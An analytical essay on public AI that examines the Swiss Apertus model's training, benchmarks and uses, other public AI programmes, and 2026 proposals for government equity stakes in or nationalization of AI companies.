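A free public service can drive out private ones that would have served people better. CEI's main argument for this was that advanced chips and good AI engineers are scarce, so a government that buys chips and hires engineers takes them from companies and raises the price for everyone. Sitaraman and Pascal had insisted that public AI would not crowd out private investment, and even Lockwood agreed on this point. He saw "zero threat" of it because he did not expect the public version to be good enough.

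CEI's two objections are hard to combine. A public model that is already obsolete when it launches will not take many customers from OpenAI, though it could still waste chips and engineers' time. If it is good enough to take customers, it will achieve some of what its supporters want.

A free public model might hurt small companies most. If it were a year behind the frontier, it would compete most directly with firms that sell cheap access to older or open-weight models. The leading companies would keep the customers who need the newest models, so a public option priced too low could leave the private market more concentrated than before. Charging what the service costs to run would reduce this risk. The Public AI Network allows for that and also suggests subsidies for disadvantaged groups. Supplying computing power to small companies would help them more directly.

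### Who would control the public provider?

The most serious objection is that a government that runs a chatbot could shape its answers or read the questions people ask it, including those about elections, wars and their own legal troubles. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argued that the history of state control over communications technology shows dangers to speech and freedom as well as to competition. He was mainly opposing proposals for the government to own shares in AI companies, but the worry applies at least as much to a government-run chatbot.

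Using a public AI service would be optional, which partly guards against government control of information. A government with one model among many cannot hide information that the others provide. This protects people who have good alternatives more than those who can afford only the free service, who may also be the people most dependent on government decisions.

The journalist Max Read pointed to the Constitution as another protection. In *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?*, he recalled his earlier idea of a public social network, which would have to respect free speech under the First Amendment and protect users' data under the Fourth, duties that private companies don't have. The argument is weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because American courts generally let a government choose what it says, and they might treat a public chatbot's answers as government speech.

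Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledged that the US government had spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. They wanted strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Lockwood asked why only public AI should have such rules. He has a point, since a general privacy law would protect people from both companies and the government. But a government has particular reasons to want people's conversations, and it can arrest people for what it finds.

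Political capture is a more ordinary danger. Nighohossian predicted that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and that the strongest would win, whatever the cost. He also expected requirements to use union workers or American equipment, like those he said politicians had attached to federal subsidies for chip factories. Empire AI shows how hard it is to separate capture from policy. New York put the centre in Buffalo, where hydropower is plentiful. Read quotes supporters who praise the choice for spreading the economic benefits beyond New York City, but a critic could call it a favour to one region.

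*Who Decides What Public Money Builds* (Cominassi and Bani) argues that public money is only the start. It treats decisions about who pays for AI, who controls it and what it is for as unavoidably political, and argues that Europeans should make them democratically. Cominassi and Bani want politicians to put these choices to voters in the 2027 national elections in France and Italy. An election can give a public model a legitimate purpose, but it is a very imprecise way to supervise a chatbot because voters choose between parties on many issues at once.

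The Public AI Network proposes closer supervision of the provider, which could come from a public regulator or a citizens' assembly with formal powers. People would keep the right to opt out and to contest automated decisions. The network cites the BBC as a model because its charter sets out a public purpose. Schneier and colleagues add that governments should train and keep their own AI experts, because without these experts officials could not tell whether a contractor or an agency was misleading them.

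These safeguards conflict with one another. If elected politicians can direct the service, voters can hold them responsible for it, but the politicians can also abuse it. An independent board makes abuse harder but gives voters less control. A charter can divide these powers, for example by letting the legislature set the budget and purpose while a separate body decides how the model answers. The legislature could still cut the service's funding if it disliked the answers.

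Publishing the public model's weights would give users a protection that no board could, because a later government could not take the weights back. Read wanted public models to be fully open source. Sitaraman and Pascal deliberately set aside the dispute over open and closed models. An open public frontier model would carry as serious a risk of misuse as an open private one. A public model a year behind the frontier would add much less risk, because attackers could already download a better open-weight model.

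## What have publicly built models achieved so far?

Switzerland has a large language model that public institutions built and give away. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on 2 September 2025. According to SwissCommunity's *Apertus*, project co-leader Antoine Bosselut says it is all about democratising AI. He was talking about its open-source release, so he mainly meant democratising AI development.

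### How Switzerland built it

The public paid for most of Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus* lists more than 10 million GPU hours (each one hour's use of one AI chip) on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, for this and related models. If a GPU hour cost $2 to rent, the computing alone would be worth a little over $20 million. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, also contributed, as did partners such as the telecoms company Swisscom.

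Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main training run for the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours on up to 4,096 NVIDIA chips, which they estimate came to 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which performed nearly as well as GPT-5. It is about a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. So a national computing centre can supply as much compute as a leading Chinese company seems to have used, though not as much as OpenAI. The engineers had to disable a faulty feature in NVIDIA's driver before training ran steadily.

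The training data consisted of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 40% of them in languages other than English. The team used only openly available material and left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling. It also applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web, which removed earlier years' data from sites that had only recently opted out.

The team trained Apertus with a "Goldfish" method, which skips some tokens when updating the model so that it cannot learn long passages word for word. They then tested it on passages from books that they had put into the training data up to 128 times. It largely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 passages. All 22 were from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear all over the web in slightly different layouts.

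Apertus's initial training data covers 1,811 languages, but the model cannot necessarily use them all. Its later training in answering users covered 149 languages, and the tests covered 94.

The team released the model's weights, training code, data preparation scripts and many intermediate versions under a licence that allows commercial use. This makes the model open source in the strict sense, and a later Swiss government could not withdraw the release.

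The team also published a charter of eleven principles for the model's behaviour, based on Swiss values. In a survey, an average of 97% of respondents who took a side on a principle thought chatbots should follow it. Respondents ranked "collective decision-making" among the less important principles. The survey is a modest form of democratic governance, because people could approve or rank the principles but the researchers decided how to use them. To train Apertus to follow the charter on controversial subjects, the researchers had Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, grade its answers.

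### How good it is

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with other models that anyone can download, but not with closed ones. The table gives percentage scores for the larger Apertus model and for models from Meta, Alibaba and Google.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 67.8 | 71.1 |
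| Programming (HumanEval, ten attempts) | 73.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 89.3 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 67.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 49.8 |

Llama 3.3, which Meta had released nine months before Apertus, did better even on questions about Switzerland. But Apertus led on common sense across many languages, and it was better than Llama 3.3 at translating between German and six written varieties of Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages.

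Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was already around two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). This is the only estimate of the gap and it is one engineer's judgement, but it is consistent with the table. If it is right, Apertus was also well behind the best open-weight models, which trail closed ones by months.

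Compute does not explain the whole gap, since Kimi K2.5 did so well with a similar amount. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme, blames the data, because a truly open model has to leave some of it out. That is probably part of the answer, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues also point out that most of the models they compared, unlike Apertus, had been trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which improves performance in mathematics and programming.

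The next version, Apertus 1.5, supports the idea that technique mattered too. Released on 24 July 2026, it follows the same data rules, and its developers trained the 70B model on 2 trillion more tokens. It also accepts images and audio and handles documents four times as long. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested it before the final stages that prepare a model for conversation. The table compares it with the EU-funded EuroLLM, OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

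| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | EuroLLM 22B | OLMo 3 32B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 67.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| Reasoning, mathematics and code (average) | 42.6 | 58.3 | 48.9 | 67.5 | 82.8 |
| Multilingual tasks (average) | 52.7 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 46.4 | 53.6 |

Apertus became much better at mathematics and programming without relaxing its data rules, so those rules cannot have caused all of the original gap. It is still far behind Qwen3.5, which has less than half as many parameters and has now slightly overtaken it on these multilingual tasks too. OLMo 3 is as open as Apertus and better at reasoning, which suggests that a model can be fully open without the state building it. However, after its final training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 followed instructions better than every other model of its size that Xu and colleagues tested,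 including Alibaba's.

These tests barely measure performance in rare languages, where a public model may be most useful because companies have less reason to invest. In October 2026 the Swiss media site persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha* that Apertus had become considerably better at translating into Romansh. The umbrella organisation for Romansh speakers said its own translation system had contributed to the improvement. This is a good example of democratizing development because a small language community helped improve a model that it can also keep.

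Apertus's limited ability also makes it safer to release. In one safety test, the smaller Apertus 1.5 complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% of those that people had worded to get around refusals. Xu and colleagues accept that the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability, not their training to refuse. If Apertus caught up with the most capable models, it would lose that defence, and anyone could still download it.

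### Who uses it

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Ibrahim notes that downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a model many times and never run it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 models that others had derived from Apertus. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026.

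Some deployments reduce dependence on private companies. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents in-house, which CSCS (2026) says lets it avoid commercial providers. The canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on local machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one of the foundations for medical models whose training others can inspect.

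The project also trains people. SATW's *Compliant by design* points out that few students anywhere work on a modern AI model as part of their studies, as they can at ETH Zurich and EPFL. This training may be one of the project's more valuable results, since Schneier and colleagues want governments to have their own AI experts.

Apertus is less developed as a service for the general public. Swisscom offers it to business customers, and CSCS runs it for Swiss academics. Anyone can chat with it for free on a website run by Public AI, the model's official international host. For the first version, Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) announced more than 115,000 GPU hours on 20 computer clusters in at least five countries. That is enough to run about 13 GPUs for a year, far less than the resources behind ChatGPT.

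Even so, Apertus takes a significant share of Switzerland's public AI computing, which researchers in other fields also want to use. Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that people disagree about whether it should take so much. The roadmap schedules version 2.0 for 2027, so the disagreement will presumably continue.

### Other public programmes

AI Singapore's SEA-LION project has taken a cheaper route, adapting existing models, including Apertus, to Southeast Asian languages instead of training each model from scratch. Singapore announced a S$70 million programme for this kind of work in December 2023. Teo said the team chose Apertus because researchers can see exactly what data went into it. Adaptation lets a small country start from the best model available, but it depends on others continuing to publish good ones.

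The United States has concentrated on computing power. The National Science Foundation began the National AI Research Resource pilot, through which researchers apply for computer time, in January 2024. California's version, CalCompute, was still largely a plan when the state passed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law asks a consortium to design a public computing cluster and report by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

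Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and a goal of reaching $2.5 billion over five years. Its backers included the French government and several foundations, as well as Google and Salesforce. Companies may have good reasons to support the fund, but it is unlikely to create serious competition for them because it relies partly on their support.

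| Programme | What is publicly owned | Who may use it | Who decides | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | The supercomputer; the model is free for all to keep | Anyone who accepts the terms of use | Researchers at public institutions | About two years at launch, by one estimate |
| SEA-LION | The adaptations, which are free to download | Anyone | AI Singapore | Depends on the model it adapts |
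| National AI Research Resource pilot | Some of the computers | Researchers and teachers in the US who apply | The National Science Foundation and partner agencies | Supplies computing, not a model |
| CalCompute | A planned computing cluster | For the consortium to propose | The state legislature, advised by the consortium | Supplies computing, not a model |
| Current AI | Nothing directly; it funds other groups' work | Groups that it supports | Its own leadership | Supplies money, not a model |

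Only Apertus was trained from scratch by a public team on a public computer. None of the five gives ordinary people a permanent right to use a public AI service, which was one of the Public AI Network's conditions.

### Has any of this changed what private companies do?

Nobody appears to have documented a private company cutting its prices, improving its terms or changing its rules on training data because of a public model. Such an effect would be hard to detect because the cost of AI is falling so fast anyway. But the best available comparison suggests that Apertus is not yet able to have this effect.

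Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, runs two versions of a chatbot that answers questions about the city, one using Apertus and the other an OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that Apertus cost roughly four times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. To keep costs similar, Liip gave Apertus half as much source material with each question as it gave the OpenAI model.

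| Measure | Apertus 1.5 70B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 20 identical questions (out of 6) | 4.70 | 5.15 |
| Acceptable answers to those questions | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Good answers in real use | 59% | 87% |
| How closely answers in real use kept to their sources (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Apertus did nearly as well as Luna on 25 real questions that Liip put to both systems, scoring 4.92 against 5.08. The test is small, and it does not compare the models alone, because the Apertus version also used a weaker search system that sometimes found outdated documents. When someone asked for the mayor's name, the search system failed to find it and Apertus answered that it did not know, whereas version 1.0 had named the previous mayor.

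Price is the bigger problem for the theory of a public option, since few customers will switch to a model that costs four times as much and performs slightly worse. Liip thinks a model sized between the two existing versions would be better value.

Customers such as Ticino's migration office, by contrast, will not send their documents to an outside company at any price. They can choose between Apertus and other models they can run themselves, many of which are also free and more capable. Apertus's advantage over these models is that users can know what went into it, which may be worth a lot to a government but puts little pressure on OpenAI.

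The Swiss team did not set out to provide that pressure. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". A government could still use it to bargain with suppliers, as Sitaraman and Pascal hoped, but there is no public record of anyone trying this. Liip told Ibrahim that it had not yet used Apertus in any client project, and the main version of its Zurich chatbot runs on GPT-5.6 Luna.

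## Would public shares in AI companies spread power or only money?

Public models have so far put little pressure on companies such as OpenAI. In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed another way to give the public a stake in AI by having the government own part of the companies.

A share can bring its owner income, from dividends or a rising price, and it can carry votes, mainly for choosing directors. An owner with enough votes may gain some control over what the company's models do, because directors can tell managers what to train, release or withhold. But an owner can easily have the income without the votes or the control.

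A 5% government stake in a company worth $852 billion would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the shares had no votes, the government would have no say in the company's decisions. Even if they had votes, the other owners could outvote the government by 95 to 5. OpenAI's non-profit, by contrast, controls the company with a minority of the shares.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5% offer

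OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026, in a paper of policy ideas that it called "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The magazine editor Nathan Gardels quotes the proposal at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out where the fund's first assets would come from. Gardels notes that the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares, so most people gain little when AI companies rise in value.

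In the same paper, OpenAI argued that people should be able to share in an economy built on AI without having the strongest systems themselves. They would need useful, affordable and private AI, while some stronger systems might have to stay under control for safety. Altman's 2015 argument, by contrast, relied on many people having AI strong enough to contain a bad one. The fund would give people money, which they could not use to contain such an AI.

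Altman has elsewhere suggested filling such a fund by taxing companies above a certain valuation 2.5% of their market value each year, paid in shares. If the companies paid with new shares and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after 28. Those stakes could eventually bring a great deal of power, but only if the shares carried votes.

President Trump was also interested, having ordered two departments in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund. In June 2026 he said he would meet AI executives to discuss giving something back, and promised that "the public will become very rich" (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of their profits. Trump's administration already had stakes in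 other companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

Altman visited Senator Bernie Sanders that month, just after Sanders had announced a plan for the public to own half of the big AI companies. Altman said he also wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*). On 2 July, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting 5% from each leading AI company (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). OpenAI would donate its shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them, but the two sides had not agreed final terms (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*).

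Trump would probably need Congress to set up a fund. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute pointed out that no formal fund existed and that an executive order could not create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). In late August Zuckerman was still discussing the fund as a proposal.

### Senator Sanders's half

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax, payable only in newly issued shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI or advanced robotics. *An End to AI Competition?*, from American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The government would hold half of every class of share, so founders could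 not keep control through a special class with extra votes. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would owe the government an equal number.

"AI" here includes data centres, chips and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and no company outside AI could own an AI company. Microsoft would therefore have to give up its stake in OpenAI or separate it from the business that sells Office. But one company could still own chips, data centres and models, which Sitaraman and Pascal had wanted to separate.

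In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated the fund's value at $7 trillion. A 5% annual payout would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education and housing.

The senator's office did not explain where that much cash would come from. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. If the money came from dividends, the companies would have to pay the same dividend to their private owners, for a total of $700 billion a year. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both struggled to make a profit. The fund could choose to sell some shares to raise the money, but the public would lose votes with each sale. If the fund received no dividends and sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten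 years.

Seven commissioners would cast those votes. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They would have to publish their votes at least every three months and elect as many company directors as their shares allowed. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense.

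| Proposal | Income | Votes | Control over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Investment returns, perhaps paid to citizens | Not specified | None proposed |
| Altman's reported 5% | Returns on a small stake | Too few to win a contested vote | None reported |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 5% of the fund's value each year | Half, in every class of share | Indirect, through company directors |

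The Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no later action. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### What half the votes would buy

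In an op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders said that the government would have equal representation on each board and could block harmful decisions. Half the votes are enough to block a proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one that everyone else votes against. However, many small shareholders do not vote. If holders of a fifth of the private half did not vote, the government would have about 56% of the votes cast and could usually choose the directors. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the platform of the Abdul for Senate campaign, would guarantee a majority by putting "50%+1" of the board under democratic control.

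Directors can still find it hard to control a laboratory, as OpenAI's board did in 2023 when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. That threat would be weaker under the senator's bill, because the government would also own half of Microsoft's AI business.

Government directors would be most useful in supervising models that a company keeps for itself. Regulators may not know what to ask about such a model, but a director could find out what the model can do and object before the company used it. The public would learn less, because the commission's yearly report on its work in boardrooms would leave out companies' confidential information.

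The government can also control companies without owning them. It sets safety rules for aircraft and medicines, and Abdul for Senate mentions that utility commissions can veto major decisions by electricity companies. A safety law would apply to every AI company, including those too small for the senator's tax. Shareholder votes can address problems that lawmakers did not anticipate, but they leave much more to the commissioners' judgement.

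### A government that lives on AI profits

The data scientist Nathan Sanders, who proposed a public option for AI with Bruce Schneier in 2023, opposed relying on shares. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the two agreed with Senator Bernie Sanders that AI was concentrating wealth and power, but argued that a government with a large stake in AI companies would want to loosen regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI whether or not it suited the task. If Nvidia's market value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the proposed fund's Nvidia shares would double in value, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

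Their main evidence was Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They wrote that those stakes had not made the companies greener, and that depending on them had held the government back from acting on climate change. The comparison is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of owning shares, because the fund gets its money from Norway's own oil. The government would have had reason to protect the industry even without owning shares in it. The fund also invests in thousands of other companies, as Zuckerman points out, which makes Norway less dependent on oil.

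Nathan Sanders and Schneier preferred to raise money through taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centres use, and to influence AI through public models. Taxes create some of the same dependence, because a government that taxes data centres' energy use collects more when companies build more data centres. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If it also owned half of an AI company, its claim on an extra dollar of profit would rise from 21 cents to about 60. With a 5% stake, it would be about 25 cents. The objection about dependence is therefore serious for the senator's plan for a 50% stake but fairly weak for Altman's plan for 5%.

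The senator's bill partly answers it by giving the commissioners goals other than profit. They would have to keep the companies solvent but not maximise their value. Voters might be harder to shield from the profit motive, because their yearly payout would depend on share prices. If a new safety law cut the value of AI companies by a fifth, each person's payment would fall by about $200. A diversified fund like the one OpenAI proposed would reduce this effect, but it would also have fewer votes in each AI company.

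Nathan Sanders and Schneier suspected that AI billionaires were open to public ownership because they expected to get back more in favourable policies than they gave up. Zuckerman likewise thought a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Altman's preference for 5% over 50% fits this suspicion, but almost any chief executive would rather give away less of the company.

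A "golden share", which gives its holder special rights such as a veto over certain decisions, could separate control from profit. The Trump administration took one in US Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. In an AI company, a golden share could let the government veto the release of a dangerous model without giving it any income to protect. But it would not spread wealth, and it would give its holder a strong power.

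### Does state ownership concentrate power?

In his article for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization and outright government ownership "hard" nationalization. He rejects both. He argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try different ones, but that if the government were a co-owner, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which technical approaches to develop and which uses of AI were acceptable. He would rather deal with AI's risks through broad taxes and general regulations.

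This is close to the distribution argument. Musk and Altman also wanted many independent holders of AI, whereas the senator's bill would give half the votes in every large American AI company to the same seven people. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could draw up all the lists and fill four of the seven seats. The commissioners' five-year terms are not staggered, so they could all end at about the same time.

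DeHaven doubted that the government could stay neutral as a part-owner of AI companies that it also buys from, taxes and investigates, and can sue, prosecute or subsidise. American Action Forum expected suppliers to worry less about having the best product and more about having "the best relationship with the White House". It also thought private directors might change their votes for fear of government retaliation. If that happened, the government would have more influence than its half of the votes gives it.

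American Action Forum raised another problem with having one owner in every boardroom. US antitrust law generally bars a person from being a director of two competing companies, because rivals that share directors may stop competing. The senator's bill forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors, but the group asked how anyone could enforce this when all the government's directors would have the same goals.

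Some coordination might be good for safety. Laboratories in Gan's model slow down under a common rule, and an owner of half of every laboratory would have reason to care about more of the danger than any single laboratory does. Senator Sanders says he wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but if the commission voted to slow two rival laboratories at once, it might break his bill's rule against coordination. He could fix this by adding an exception for safety, but that would give the commissioners even more power.

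Elizabeth Wilkins and Todd Tucker defended public stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), published in The Nation. They thought the main question was whether the public would have any meaningful say while a handful of companies changed work and public discussion. They did not defend the way Trump had acquired stakes for the government, with little or no public debate. But they noted that the Intel stake was already worth five times what the government had paid, and that states in Europe and Asia commonly own shares in companies, such as Volkswagen and Renault. They credited such stakes with limiting the loss of jobs to other countries.

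This is a good reply to anyone who thinks public shareholding must lead to authoritarian rule, since Germany and France are democracies. It is weaker evidence that shareholding would give people power over AI. Keeping a car factory open is a simpler demand than deciding how a laboratory should train its next model, and owning part of one carmaker gives a government less power than holding half the votes in all of them. Wilkins and Tucker are right, though, that rejecting public ownership would leave power with the companies' existing owners. Thierer's answer depends on competition among those companies, and only a few of them can afford to train the strongest models.

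### Nationalizing the companies if they fail

In August Schneier and Nathan Sanders went much further than Senator Sanders had. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argued that both companies might prove worthless to investors but still be useful to the public. New models are expensive and lose their value within months, rival models are similar, and developers of open-weight models give comparable ones away. If the two companies collapsed for these reasons, Schneier and Nathan Sanders wanted the government to take them over.

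They would divide each company in two. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, as many already do with water and electricity. The laboratories would train only on licensed data, take no money from advertisers, and pursue useful AI instead of AGI. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would accept civil service pay or leave.

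A public laboratory would avoid the conflict that Nathan Sanders and Schneier found in the senator's plan, because it would have no share price to protect. But it would make DeHaven's problem worse, since the government would be regulating itself. It would also be expensive. Nathan Sanders and Schneier pointed to the $200 billion that Congress already spends on research and development, but Anthropic alone has been spending on computing at about a fifth of that rate.

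Their condition also limits what the plan could do about concentrated power. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail because anyone can get models nearly as good for free, little of their power will be left to take over, and if they pull far ahead of everyone else, the condition will not apply. The government would have a stronger case for stepping in if a company ran out of money while holding a dangerous unreleased model. The company's creditors would want to sell whatever was valuable, including the weights, and the government would have good reason to stop them from selling to the highest bidder.
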